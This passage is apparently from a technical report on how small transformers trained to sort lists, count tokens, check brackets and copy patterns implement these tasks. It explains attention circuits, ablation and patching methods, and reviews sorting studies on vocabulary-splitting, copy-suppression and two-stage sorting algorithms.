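# Small transformers trained to sort, count, match brackets and copy: the mechanisms they learn and how reliably they recur

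## Background: the tasks, the models and what counts as a mechanism

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes an output from it. Today's large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a large set of examples, but nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights and from the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on a given input. This is difficult for large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 96 layers. Some researchers therefore study transformers with one to three layers, trained on puzzles that a programmer could solve in a few lines of code.

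### Four tasks

The first task is sorting a list. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) uses sequences such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8, where SEP is a separator. The model produces the sorted half one number at a time. At SEP it should output 3, at 3 it should output 5, and at 5 it should output 8. Since no number occurs twice in a list, the model only has to repeat one step: find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. The gap is the difference between two neighbours in the sorted list (here 2, then 3).

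In the histogram task, the model must output, at each position, the number of times that position's symbol occurs in the whole input. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) gives the example input A B D D B B, for which the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

Bracket checking is a yes-or-no task. The string (()) is correct and the string ((( is not. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, write the rule as two conditions. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Correct nesting requires

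$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j.$$

The string ))(( meets the first condition but fails the second. Mathematicians call the set of correctly nested strings a Dyck language, and Dyck-1 is the version with one type of bracket. With more types, each closing bracket must also match the type of its opening bracket: [()] is valid, while ([)] is not. Having several types also allows a related task, in which the model predicts the next bracket instead of classifying a finished string. After [(, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ).

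In the last task, the model has to continue a pattern it has already seen. Given K T R M K, it should output T, because T followed K the first time. Researchers usually attribute this ability to the induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier K and copies what came after it.

### The parts of a small transformer

Each symbol of the input is a token. A lookup table, the embedding $W_E$, assigns every token a vector. In the baseline sorter of Urdshals and Urdshals, this vector is a list of 96 numbers. Many transformers add a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's position in the sequence. Without it, a 5 has the same vector wherever it appears. Several of the small models omit the positional encoding. In the histogram task, position is irrelevant because shuffling the input shuffles the answers in the same way. For sorting, Gatmiry, Henry and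 colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, argue that a model that encodes absolute position is structurally unable to generalise to sequences longer than those in its training.

Each position has a vector that starts as its embedding. Each later component reads this vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A late layer can use what any earlier layer wrote, unless another component has cancelled it by writing its negative.

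Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head does so in a few steps. From the residual vector $x_i$ at each position it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The score with which position $i$ attends to position $j$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, usually divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores of one position into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If $A_{ij}$ is the resulting weight, the head adds

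$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. The table of all the $A_{ij}$ is the attention pattern. In most of the models a causal mask sets the weight on later positions to zero, so that the model cannot read the answer it is supposed to predict. Several heads in the same layer run side by side, and their outputs simply add up.

Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head computes averages rather than totals, which makes counting harder. A head that attends equally to every B in a sequence, and to nothing else, returns the same average whether there is one B or six. A start-of-sequence token, an extra symbol that researchers place in front of every input, can solve this problem. If a position attends with equal scores to the start token and to each of $n$ copies of B, the start token receives the weight $1/(n+1)$, which depends on the count.

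Elhage and colleagues showed that the work of a head falls into two separable parts, namely where it attends and what it writes once it has attended. To see the parts in terms of tokens, one multiplies each through to the embedding at one end and, for the second, to the unembedding $W_U$ at the other (the unembedding is the matrix that converts the final residual vector into one score, or logit, for every possible output):

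$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E, \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

Both are square tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry of the QK circuit is the score, before softmax, with which one token attends to another. Each entry of the OV circuit is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. If the diagonal entries of the OV circuit are large and positive, attending to a token raises that token's own logit, so the head copies. Urdshals and Urdshals write the same products in the reverse order, $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ and $W_E W_Q W_K^{\top} W_E^{\top}$, because the library they use, TransformerLens, stores its matrices transposed.

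These products fully describe a head only in the first layer, and only if no positional encoding adds further terms. A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that the first layer has already added to, and its queries, keys and values may all depend on that addition. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It lets two layers do things that one layer with more heads cannot, and their main example is the induction head.

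The other large component is the feed-forward layer, which acts on each position separately. Behrens and colleagues write it as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each column of $W_1$ defines a hidden neuron that responds when the vector $x$ points far enough in a certain direction, and $W_2$ determines what the response adds to the output. One attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer makes up a standard transformer layer. Some of the small models leave the feed-forward part out, mainly because it is harder to interpret; Elhage and colleagues concede that they had much less success with it. Most models also rescale their vectors between components (layer normalisation), a step that analyses of the weights often ignore or fold into the neighbouring matrices.

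Where a model outputs its answer depends on the task. The sorters and pattern copiers predict the next token, the histogram models output a count at each position, and Li and colleagues' bracket checkers output their answer at an end-of-sequence token.

### Same behaviour, same rule, same mechanism

In this report, a mechanism is the sequence of steps by which a particular trained model turns its input into its output, tied to identified parts of the network. It differs from the task, which only specifies the correct output, and from the rule that describes the model's behaviour, because models that follow the same rule can take different steps. For example, two bracket checkers may both accept exactly the well-nested strings, but one may compare running totals while the other searches for a single offending bracket. Two models may also take the same steps using different parts, as when head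 0 in one does what head 1 does in the other.

This makes it unclear how to compare two models. Comparing raw weights is of little use because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model does. Two networks with entirely different weights may therefore have the same mechanism. The QK and OV circuits are unaffected by such a rotation because they run from tokens to tokens, which is much of their appeal. But deciding which differences count still takes some judgement.

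Models with the same design and task can still differ because training involves chance. A seed is a number that fixes this randomness, and it can determine the initial weights, the order in which the model sees its training examples, or both. Gatmiry and colleagues vary the initial weights and hold the data order fixed. Li and colleagues vary both, with five seeds for the weights and three for the order, which gives fifteen models for each combination of settings and 270 models in all.

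Chance matters most when the training data are consistent with more than one rule. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if they are of a kind that training did not cover. Li and colleagues train models on bracket strings that either nest properly and have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or do neither. They deliberately leave out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers in the wrong order. A model can then score perfectly by checking that the brackets nest properly (the Nested rule) or by checking only that the numbers are equal (the Equal-Count rule). *Patterning* (2026) uses its own version of this set-up and notes that the data are consistent with either rule, so only the excluded strings can be used to tell which one a model follows. In sorting, the usual out-of-distribution test is length. Gatmiry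 and colleagues train most of their models on lists of 16 numbers and then test them on every length from 2 up to the size of the vocabulary. A model that still answers correctly on the longer lists shows length generalisation.

Tests of this sort can distinguish between two rules, but telling apart two mechanisms that follow the same rule requires examining the model's internals.

### Kinds of evidence

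Reading the weights is the most direct method. For a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, the QK and OV circuits are a nearly complete description. In the baseline sorter, each is a table of 52 by 52 entries, which fits on a page as a heatmap. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, as Elhage and colleagues note, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Because the tables cover every token, they also provide evidence about how the model handles untested inputs. But a table can mislead. A head may show no weight on some token only because another head already handles it, and QK scores for different query tokens are not on a common scale. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that inspecting a single component in isolation cannot reliably identify the whole model's algorithm. A demanding check is to write the supposed algorithm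 into a new set of weights by hand and compare its behaviour with the original, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did in *Zoom In* for a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier.

Attention patterns are easier to obtain and easier to over-interpret. A pattern shows which positions a head reads from on a given input. It doesn't show what information the head takes from those positions, which depends on its OV circuit, or whether any later component uses that information. A pattern that matches the textbook procedure, such as a head attending to the last unclosed bracket, is a good source of hypotheses but not yet evidence that the model needs the head. Li and colleagues defend a more modest use of patterns, arguing that across many models a pattern may reliably indicate which rule a model follows even if it doesn't implement that rule.

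A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations. To test whether a bracket checker tracks depth, the number of brackets still open, they record the residual stream at each position over many strings and fit a linear formula that predicts depth from it. A good fit shows that a linear formula can extract depth from the residual stream, but not that the model uses this information. A more powerful probe may itself compute depth from simpler information in the activations. Wen and colleagues note that probing results often depend closely on architecture and task design.

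To show that the model uses something, one has to interfere with it. Ablation means removing or neutralising a part of the model and measuring how the output changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the common methods: overwriting the part's activation with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input. Zeros and averages may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and a failure in that state is weak evidence about how the network normally works. Li and colleagues use a gentler variant for attention, in which they force every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

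If accuracy collapses after a component is ablated, the behaviour depended on that component, but the ablation does not show how. If accuracy holds, Li and colleagues warn that the component may still have been in use, because a second component may take over its work, perhaps on familiar inputs but not on unusual ones. They therefore regard a negative ablation result as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

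Replacing activations, or activation patching, is more precise. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect. For the copying task these could be K T R M K, where the answer is T, and K S R M K, where it is S. The researcher runs the model on the first (clean) input and stores the output of one head, then runs it on the second (corrupted) input with the stored value in place of the head's own. If the answer changes from S to T, the head's output carried the identity of the token to copy. The usual score sets the effect in proportion:

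$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $m$ might be the logit of T minus the logit of S. A score of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and a score of 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full.

Patching can also copy a corrupted value into a clean run. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that the two directions reveal different kinds of logic. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring the clean value of one head rescues the corrupted run, but corrupting one head does not harm the clean run, because the other still works. If both heads are necessary, the results are reversed. Patching one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)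 adds that the choice of metric and the way the input is corrupted can also change the conclusion.

The purpose of a test also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes replacing components one at a time to find out which matter (exploratory work) from replacing many at once to check that a proposed account is complete (confirmatory work). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, calls the evidence for a circuit strong only when replacement restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler substitute preserves it, and all three results hold on examples not used in the search. Few accounts of trained models, even tiny ones, meet all four criteria.

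### Why these tasks, and what researchers hoped to find

Ordinary software already sorts lists and matches brackets perfectly. Researchers train transformers on these tasks because the right answer is never in doubt and the correct procedures are familiar, so they know what to look for. The tasks also isolate abilities that matter elsewhere. Counting requires comparing tokens and aggregating the results, and brackets have the nested, long-range structure of programming languages and, to a degree, of natural ones. The models are small enough to inspect part by part, and they take little compute to train. Urdshals and Urdshals trained theirs on consumer graphics cards. Researchers can therefore train models on the same task tens or hundreds of times and check whether the result is the same each time. A program can also generate fresh examples without limit, so a model is very unlikely to succeed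 by memorising its training set.

Many researchers expected different models to learn the same mechanisms, at least roughly. Olah and colleagues called this the universality hypothesis in 2020 and listed it among three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Their examples came from image classifiers, and they called their own evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis holds, researchers could catalogue circuits once, like elements in a periodic table, and recognise them in every new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and study each one afresh.

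Researchers who offer a small transformer as a guide to larger ones rely on some version of the hypothesis. Urdshals and Urdshals compare such toy models to the simple organisms that biologists study to learn about complex ones. The hypothesis remains contested, and *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a conference paper on much larger language models, argues that similar behaviour on a task does not imply a shared mechanism.

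Researchers know how to sort a list, but they did not write the algorithm that a small trained transformer uses to sort one. By contrast, a compiled transformer's mechanism is known from the start because its weights are computed from a written program. A successful trained model only has to give correct outputs on the inputs it was trained for, and several procedures can usually do that. Researchers therefore cannot infer from the task's algorithm alone which algorithm a trained model runs, or whether a model trained from a different seed will run the same one.

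## One-layer transformers that sort lists

In October 2023, Callum McDougall posted a transformer trained to sort lists as part of a monthly puzzle series and invited readers to reverse-engineer it. The model had one attention layer with two heads and no feed-forward layer. McDougall published his solution a month later. Urdshals and Urdshals started from that solution in their experiments, training the same kind of model under dozens of different conditions.

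### Attending to the next number up

Suppose the model is given the list 15, 10, 12, followed by a separator, and has just output 10. It should output 12 next. In McDougall's account, the row for 10 in an attention head's QK circuit has its highest scores just above 10, and the scores decline from there. The head therefore attends mainly to 12, the smallest listed number above 10. The OV circuit has a large positive diagonal, so it copies the 12. At the next step, only 15 is above 12, so the model outputs 15. At the separator, before the model has output any numbers, the head attends to the smallest number in the list.

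How much more attention 12 gets than 15 depends on how fast the scores fall. If they fall by 1 per unit of value, 12 scores 3 higher than 15, and softmax turns this into a ratio of $e^3 \approx 20$, so about 95% of the attention goes to 12 and 5% to 15. In the list 10, 11, 12, the candidates 11 and 12 differ by only 1, so the ratio is $e \approx 2.7$ and the split is 73% to 27%. 11 still gets more attention, but learned tables are never perfectly regular, and an error of one unit in a single entry can cancel its lead. The same error would still leave 12 with about 7 times the attention of 15. Small gaps are therefore hard for this mechanism, and the single-stage solutions that Gatmiry and colleagues found in two-layer sorters fail on lists in which every gap is 1.

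McDougall's model attended to the wrong number in some closely spaced lists. Given three neighbours $x < y < z$, the position of $x$ often attended more to $z$ than to $y$, yet the model still predicted $y$, so the attention pattern alone would suggest the wrong output. The entries beside the diagonal of the OV circuit explain this. Attending to a number raises its own logit a lot, slightly raises the logits of the numbers just below it, and slightly lowers those just above. Suppose these effects are 1, 0.3 and −0.3, and that $y$ receives 45% of the attention and $z$ 55%. The logit of $y$ is then $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.3 \approx 0.62$, and that of $z$ is $0.55 - 0.45 \times 0.3 \approx 0.42$.

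Bagiński and Kolly described the basic mechanism before McDougall, in January 2023, in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. They trained one-layer attention-only transformers to sort lists and found the same attention to larger numbers, with more weight on the closer ones. The pattern was clearest with one head, and models with more heads learned more complicated algorithms. One head is therefore enough for the task, and a two-head sorter has spare capacity. Urdshals and Urdshals examined how training uses that capacity.

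### How the two heads divide the work

The baseline model has two heads, a residual stream of width 96 and a vocabulary of 52 tokens. It sorts lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. It was trained on 150,000 such lists, and its QK and OV circuits were recorded during training.

In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss falls steeply and a diagonal begins to form in the OV circuits. The loss then plateaus while both heads copy partly overlapping ranges of numbers. After that, the heads divide the numbers into non-overlapping contiguous blocks, and each head's OV diagonal is positive in its own blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. It also occurs in McDougall's published model, where one head covers roughly the numbers 28 to 37 and the other covers most of the rest.

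They explain the blocks through the slope of the attention scores. A steeper slope separates close neighbours better, but it requires a wider span of scores and therefore larger weights. Over a range of 50 numbers, a slope of 3 requires scores that span 150 units. A head that only ranks numbers within a block of ten can have a slope of 5 with a span of 50 units. Smaller blocks therefore permit steeper slopes at the same overall scale of weights. If this is right, training data with smaller gaps should produce steeper slopes and smaller blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals measured the average slope, scaled by the size of the weights, in models trained on different data. This scaled slope multiplied by the mean gap stayed close to 0.5 while the mean gap varied by about a factor of ten. The result supports the explanation, but they did not alter the slopes of a trained model to see whether its performance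 on small gaps changed accordingly.

The baseline model performs worst when the gap between consecutive numbers is large. Urdshals and Urdshals grouped its predictions by the blocks in which the current and next numbers fall. About 99% landed in regions of the QK circuits next to the diagonal, where the two numbers can be close together. The mean loss there was between 0.02 and 0.04, equivalent to a probability of about 97% for the right answer. In regions further from the diagonal, the mean loss was between 0.30 and 0.62, and the upper figure is equivalent to a probability of only about 54%. Large gaps are rare in random lists. With ten numbers drawn from 51, fewer than one gap in 250 exceeds 20, while about one in five is exactly 1, so errors on large gaps add little to the training loss. McDougall likewise reported that lists with large gaps could cause his model to make mistakes.

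### Measuring simplicity with the local learning coefficient

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that the split solution is simpler than the overlapping one that precedes it. Their main evidence is the local learning coefficient, a measure of how much one can change a model's weights without making the model noticeably worse. Consider all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is higher by less than a small amount $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume $V$ of this set shrinks too, approximately as

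$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient (the full definition has an additional logarithmic factor). If the loss rises with the square of a single weight, that weight can move by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in either direction and contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $\lambda$. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A low coefficient therefore means that the model sits in a broad basin and that its performance pins down relatively little about its weights.

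In the baseline model the coefficient rises while the model learns to sort, stays level while the heads overlap, and falls as they separate. Urdshals and Urdshals also tracked a cruder measure, the summed rank of the QK and OV matrices, which starts to drop when the coefficient does. The coefficient would be expected to fall if each head now has less to do. However, it also falls slightly in a model with one head, which has no other head to share the work with, so splitting can't be the whole reason. The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training never quite reaches, and the estimate depends on settings that the researcher has to tune. Urdshals and Urdshals rely on the order of the values at different stages, not on the values themselves.

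### Copy-suppression and one-head sorting

Vocabulary-splitting is one of three end states. Urdshals and Urdshals obtained another by training the same two-head model on lists with smaller gaps. In the baseline data, each list has ten numbers drawn without repetition from 51, so the mean gap is about 4.7 ($52/11$). They removed lists with large gaps until the mean was about 2.2.

At first this model develops like the baseline, though with more and smaller blocks. But head 1's blocks keep shrinking, and head 2 takes over the numbers they covered. When head 1's blocks have almost disappeared, its OV diagonal turns negative over the whole vocabulary, and head 2 copies the whole vocabulary. The two heads have similar QK circuits, so they attend to the same numbers, and head 1 lowers the logits that head 2 raises. This is copy-suppression, which McDougall and others had described in GPT-2.

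To test what a sorter gains from a head that works against its answer, Urdshals and Urdshals replaced that head's output with its average over the dataset. Accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly and the model's probabilities became more spread out, so the suppressing head normally makes the model a little more confident. In GPT-2, such heads seem to reduce overconfidence instead. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the general function of these heads is to calibrate confidence, raising it in a sorter that is always right and lowering it in a language model that is often wrong. The comparison is loose, because the suppressing heads in GPT-2 come after the copying heads and can read their output, whereas in the sorter both run in parallel. The ablation also doesn't explain how subtracting from the copied logits sharpens the distribution.

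In the third end state, one-head sorting, one head sorts the list and the other head's weights are orders of magnitude smaller. Urdshals and Urdshals attribute this to weight decay, a standard training method that pulls weights towards zero. If the lists are uniform enough for one head to sort them well, a second head improves the loss too little to offset this pull. In copy-suppression, an intermediate case, the second head is too weak to govern any block of numbers but still makes useful small corrections.

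### How the gaps select the end state

Urdshals and Urdshals trained two-head models on 35 variants of the data. Besides filtering out lists with large gaps, they built lists from gaps between 2 and a chosen maximum, and they varied the length of the lists and the size of the vocabulary. These are their results for the standard vocabulary of 52 tokens:

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | End state |
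|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, strongest filtering | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| Ten numbers, medium filtering | 2.2–2.4 | 2.2–2.7 | Copy-suppression |
| Ten numbers, light filtering | 2.7–3.3 | 3.9–6.3 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Ten numbers, largest gap 6 to 11 | 4.0–5.1 | 2.0–6.8 | One-head sorting |
| Ten numbers, largest gap 12 to 19 | 5.1–5.2 | 7.6–10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| Ten numbers, largest gap 21 or more | 5.2 | 10.8–11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |
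| 23 or 25 random numbers | 2.0–2.2 | 1.9–2.3 | One-head sorting |
| 4 to 22 random numbers | 2.3–10.7 | 2.6–65.2 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| 3 random numbers | 13.3 | 93.5 | None of the three |

The lists with a fixed maximum gap provide the best evidence, because the mean hardly changes once the maximum reaches 9. But the variance keeps rising, and the models change from one-head sorting to copy-suppression and then to vocabulary-splitting. In the filtered lists, the mean and the variance rise together, so it's unclear which one matters.

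The mean and variance of the gaps do not alone determine which mechanism a model learns. Filtered lists with a mean gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 lead to copy-suppression, while lists of 23 random numbers, with a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 2.3, lead to one-head sorting. At a variance of 3.9, the filtered lists lead to vocabulary-splitting, while the lists with a maximum gap of 8 lead to one-head sorting. Copy-suppression also never occurs when only the list length varies. The shape of the gap distribution or the list length must therefore also affect the outcome. Urdshals and Urdshals expect the thresholds to depend on the strength of weight decay too, but did not check.

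Two models that have just trained on the same lists can also have different mechanisms because of what they trained on earlier. A finished vocabulary-splitting model moved towards copy-suppression when its training continued on the lists with small gaps, but a copy-suppressing model kept its mechanism when trained further on the baseline lists. The paper gives two reasons. The copy-suppressing model has a much lower local learning coefficient, which suggests a broader basin that is harder to leave. Also, a vocabulary-splitting model can move gradually to copy-suppression as a head's blocks shrink until they vanish, but there is no equally gradual path back.

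Urdshals and Urdshals trained the baseline with three seeds but did not specify whether these changed the initial weights, the order of the data or both. All three models split the vocabulary, and the number of blocks differed by at most one. The researchers also ran more than one seed for some of the other datasets, and in some cases different seeds led to different end states. Their summary, and therefore the table above, lists only the most common end state. They acknowledge that they did not check seeds systematically, but they don't expect their main findings to depend on them. This is plausible for the baseline data but doubtful near the thresholds, where their own runs show that chance can determine which of two mechanisms a model learns.

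### More heads, and training without the usual aids

A sorter with one head learns the basic mechanism, and its OV circuit has faint stripes beside the diagonal. In a sorter with three heads, all three first divide the vocabulary among themselves. After about 5,900 steps, the head with the smallest share switches to copy-suppression, and the other two continue to split the vocabulary as in the baseline.

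The model with four heads takes much longer to settle. Three heads split the vocabulary while the fourth suppresses. After about 87,000 steps, two of the splitting heads cover similar numbers. By step 150,000, one of these two covers the whole vocabulary and does most of the sorting, and the other splitting heads make only minor adjustments. A researcher who stopped training at step 50,000 would therefore have described a different mechanism. A two-head model with a vocabulary of 202 tokens changes in a similar way. It first splits the vocabulary like the baseline, but in larger blocks, and late in training one head starts copying the entire range.

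Urdshals and Urdshals also removed weight decay and layer normalisation, separately and together. Without weight decay, the circuits are noisier and the split is clear only for numbers below about 20. The local learning coefficient still falls when the heads specialise, and this is their main reason for thinking that training favours simpler solutions even without an explicit penalty on large weights. The model without weight decay also reached the lowest loss of any they trained, so the baseline had cleaner circuits but performed slightly worse.

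Removing only layer normalisation makes learning much slower. The circuits collapse early into a regular pattern of very low rank, when the model gets only about 20% of its answers right. Vocabulary-splitting appears tens of thousands of steps later, and the model never reaches perfect accuracy. Because the summed rank drops long before the model can sort, low rank alone is a poor sign that a model has found a simple solution. With both aids removed, the model learns to sort and partly splits the vocabulary. Oddly, its loss is lower on the lists with small gaps than on the lists it trained on.

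Urdshals and Urdshals also corrupted the training answers by randomly swapping neighbours in the sorted half, more often when the two numbers were close. The best strategy was still to sort, but with less confidence. The two heads' OV circuits became near opposites, as in copy-suppression, but their QK circuits looked unlike those of any other model, and the local learning coefficient never dropped. Urdshals and Urdshals classify this as a separate kind of specialisation.

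### Repeated numbers and a second algorithm

All these models sort lists in which no number occurs twice. If repeats are allowed, looking for the next larger number no longer works, because after one 5 the right answer may be another 5. Qi and Zhong ran into this problem in January 2023, during a four-day project at a machine-learning bootcamp. They trained three one-layer, one-head sorters, each with about 15,000 parameters.

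The first two models had a causal mask. The first sorted ten numbers between 0 and 9, with repeats, and the second sorted ten different numbers between 0 and 14. The third had no mask, so every position could read the whole input (bidirectional attention). It sorted lists of one to ten numbers, with repeats, and wrote the $k$-th smallest number at the $k$-th position without seeing any earlier outputs. The first model sorted 98.6% of random lists correctly, and 96.8% of a harder set with many repeats. The second sorted every possible set of numbers correctly. The third, whose task looks the hardest, made no mistakes in initial testing and failed on only two of a further million lists.

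The second model used the mechanism that McDougall later described. The third used a different one, which finds the $k$-th smallest number directly. Counting $k$ from zero, it gives every candidate answer $x$ the score

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x,$$

where the $a_i$ are the numbers in the list, and outputs the $x$ with the highest score. As $x$ increases, the slope of this function is $k + 0.5$ minus the number of list elements below $x$. The slope is therefore positive up to the $k$-th element and negative beyond it. For the list 3, 10 and $k = 1$, it is 1.5 below 3, then 0.5 up to 10, and −0.5 after that, so the maximum is at 10. To compute the sum, the head attends almost equally to all the numbers, and the OV circuit turns each one into a peaked function of $x$. The term $(k+0.5)\,x$ comes from the start token, which raises the logits of large numbers and receives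 more attention at later positions. There were exceptions: the number 9 received less attention than the others, and the first position simply favoured small numbers.

Qi and Zhong suspected that the first model had learned a mixture of the two algorithms. The search for larger numbers is easy to start learning but hard to get exactly right when numbers repeat. The model's QK circuit showed the pattern for this search early in training and then shifted only partly towards equal attention. To test the idea, they trained a causal model with the head's query fixed, so that it could not depend on the number just produced. This model reached 100% accuracy and about the same loss as the bidirectional one. This is good evidence that access to the previous output had limited the first model's performance. Qi and Zhong describe only one trained model per task, so it is unclear how often a causal sorter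 would end up with such a mixture.

### Sorting by swaps

The sorters described so far learned from correct answers. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model, called an agent, tries out actions and receives rewards. The agent is given a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, and chooses two neighbours to swap. It receives a reward of 1 when the list is sorted and a penalty of 0.001 for every other swap. It is not told which swap is best, or even that the tokens stand for numbers. Each agent has one attention head, followed by linear layers. Bhalla and colleagues trained 475 agents with multiple seeds and varied the embedding dimension (the length of the vector for each token) from 2 to 128.

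They report that the last position's attention scores follow the size of the numbers, with small numbers receiving low scores. They also report that the agent swaps the neighbours whose scores differ the most. If the list 2, 6, 1, 3 has the scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the largest drop is between 6 and 1, so the agent swaps those two. Attention scores also follow numerical order in McDougall's sorter, but that model copies the number it attends to most, whereas this agent uses the differences between scores to choose a swap.

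To measure the first regularity, Bhalla and colleagues calculated the share of number pairs that the attention scores put in the right order. This share is near 50%, the level expected by chance, at very small embedding dimensions and levels off at a dimension of about 30. It then averages 87% for lists of six, or about two wrong pairs out of 15. For lists of eight, it averages 78% among agents with near-perfect accuracy, or about six wrong pairs out of 28. With embedding dimensions above 16, 99.2% of agents sorted lists of six perfectly, but only 37.4% did so for lists of eight.

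For the second regularity, accurate agents chose the swap with the largest difference in about 76% of cases, and one of the two largest in 92% to 94%. A good agent has to swap a neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order, and a shuffled list of six has only two or three of these on average. Even if the scores ordered the numbers perfectly, an agent that picked one of these pairs at random would choose the largest difference about 45% of the time and one of the two largest about 82% of the time. The 76% is well above this baseline, but the 92% to 94% adds little evidence. Bhalla and colleagues did not ablate or patch anything, so they have shown that the rule fits most of the agents' choices, not that the agents compute their choices this way.

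For lists of six, the agents trained longest already reach close to 100% accuracy at an embedding dimension of about 6. Increasing the dimension from 6 to 30 barely improves accuracy, but the proposed mechanism fits better and better. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that larger embeddings lead agents to form the mechanism more consistently, and that making a model wider than necessary may be a simple way to make it easier to interpret. The poorer average fit in small agents could mean that they run the same mechanism with more noise, or that they sort in some other way that nobody has identified.

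## Two sorting algorithms in two-layer transformers

Gatmiry and colleagues gave their sorting transformers a second attention layer, which the task does not require, and found that some of the trained models depend on it while others sort equally well without it. Qi and Zhong had already found two sorting algorithms in one-layer models, but those models differed in task or attention mask. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, two models with the same design, trained on the same lists in the same order, can learn different mechanisms because their initial weights differ.

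### Removing the second attention layer

Each layer consists of one attention head followed by a feed-forward layer. In most experiments, the training lists contain 16 different numbers between 1 and $N$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. The models have no positional encoding. In preliminary runs with positional encoding, accurate sorting depended on each token attending to itself, which made the models' algorithms harder to interpret. Every training step uses 4,096 new lists. The models reach 100% accuracy early, but training continues until step 60,000, when the loss is close to zero.

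Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained model and kept everything else, including the second feed-forward layer. The share of lists sorted without error stayed at 100% in one cluster of models and dropped to about 0% in the other. They call a model single-stage if it still sorts after the removal and two-stage if it does not. No model could sort without its first attention layer.

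The contrast is partly due to how accuracy is measured. A list counts as correct only if all 16 outputs are correct, so a model that gets 70% of its outputs right would sort only about 0.3% of lists if its errors were independent ($0.7^{16} \approx 0.003$). A two-stage model may therefore keep much of its ability without the second attention layer and still score zero. The classification also depends slightly on the criterion. In a set of 40 models with several vocabulary sizes and two list lengths, 15 counted as two-stage when the test was near-zero accuracy on whole lists, and 17 when it was less than 90% accuracy on single outputs. But the ablation result does reflect a real difference between the groups, because when the models are intact, only the two-stage ones sort lists much longer than those they trained on.

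### How each solution finds the next number

Suppose the model has just output 40, and the list also contains 43, 51, 58 and some much larger numbers. In a single-stage model, the first head attends mostly to 43 but also gives some weight to 51 and 58, so it writes a blend of the three. The model still outputs 43, and it can output the correct number even when the head gives the most weight to a wrong one.

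Gatmiry and colleagues call the numbers that receive non-negligible weight the candidate set. They hypothesise that the first head narrows the list to these candidates and that the two feed-forward layers and the unembedding pick out the right one. The correct outputs show that something after the first head resolves the blend, but not how. In McDougall's one-layer sorter, which has no feed-forward layers, the OV circuit makes a similar correction. The second head of a single-stage model almost never attends to the number the model then outputs, which fits the ablation result.

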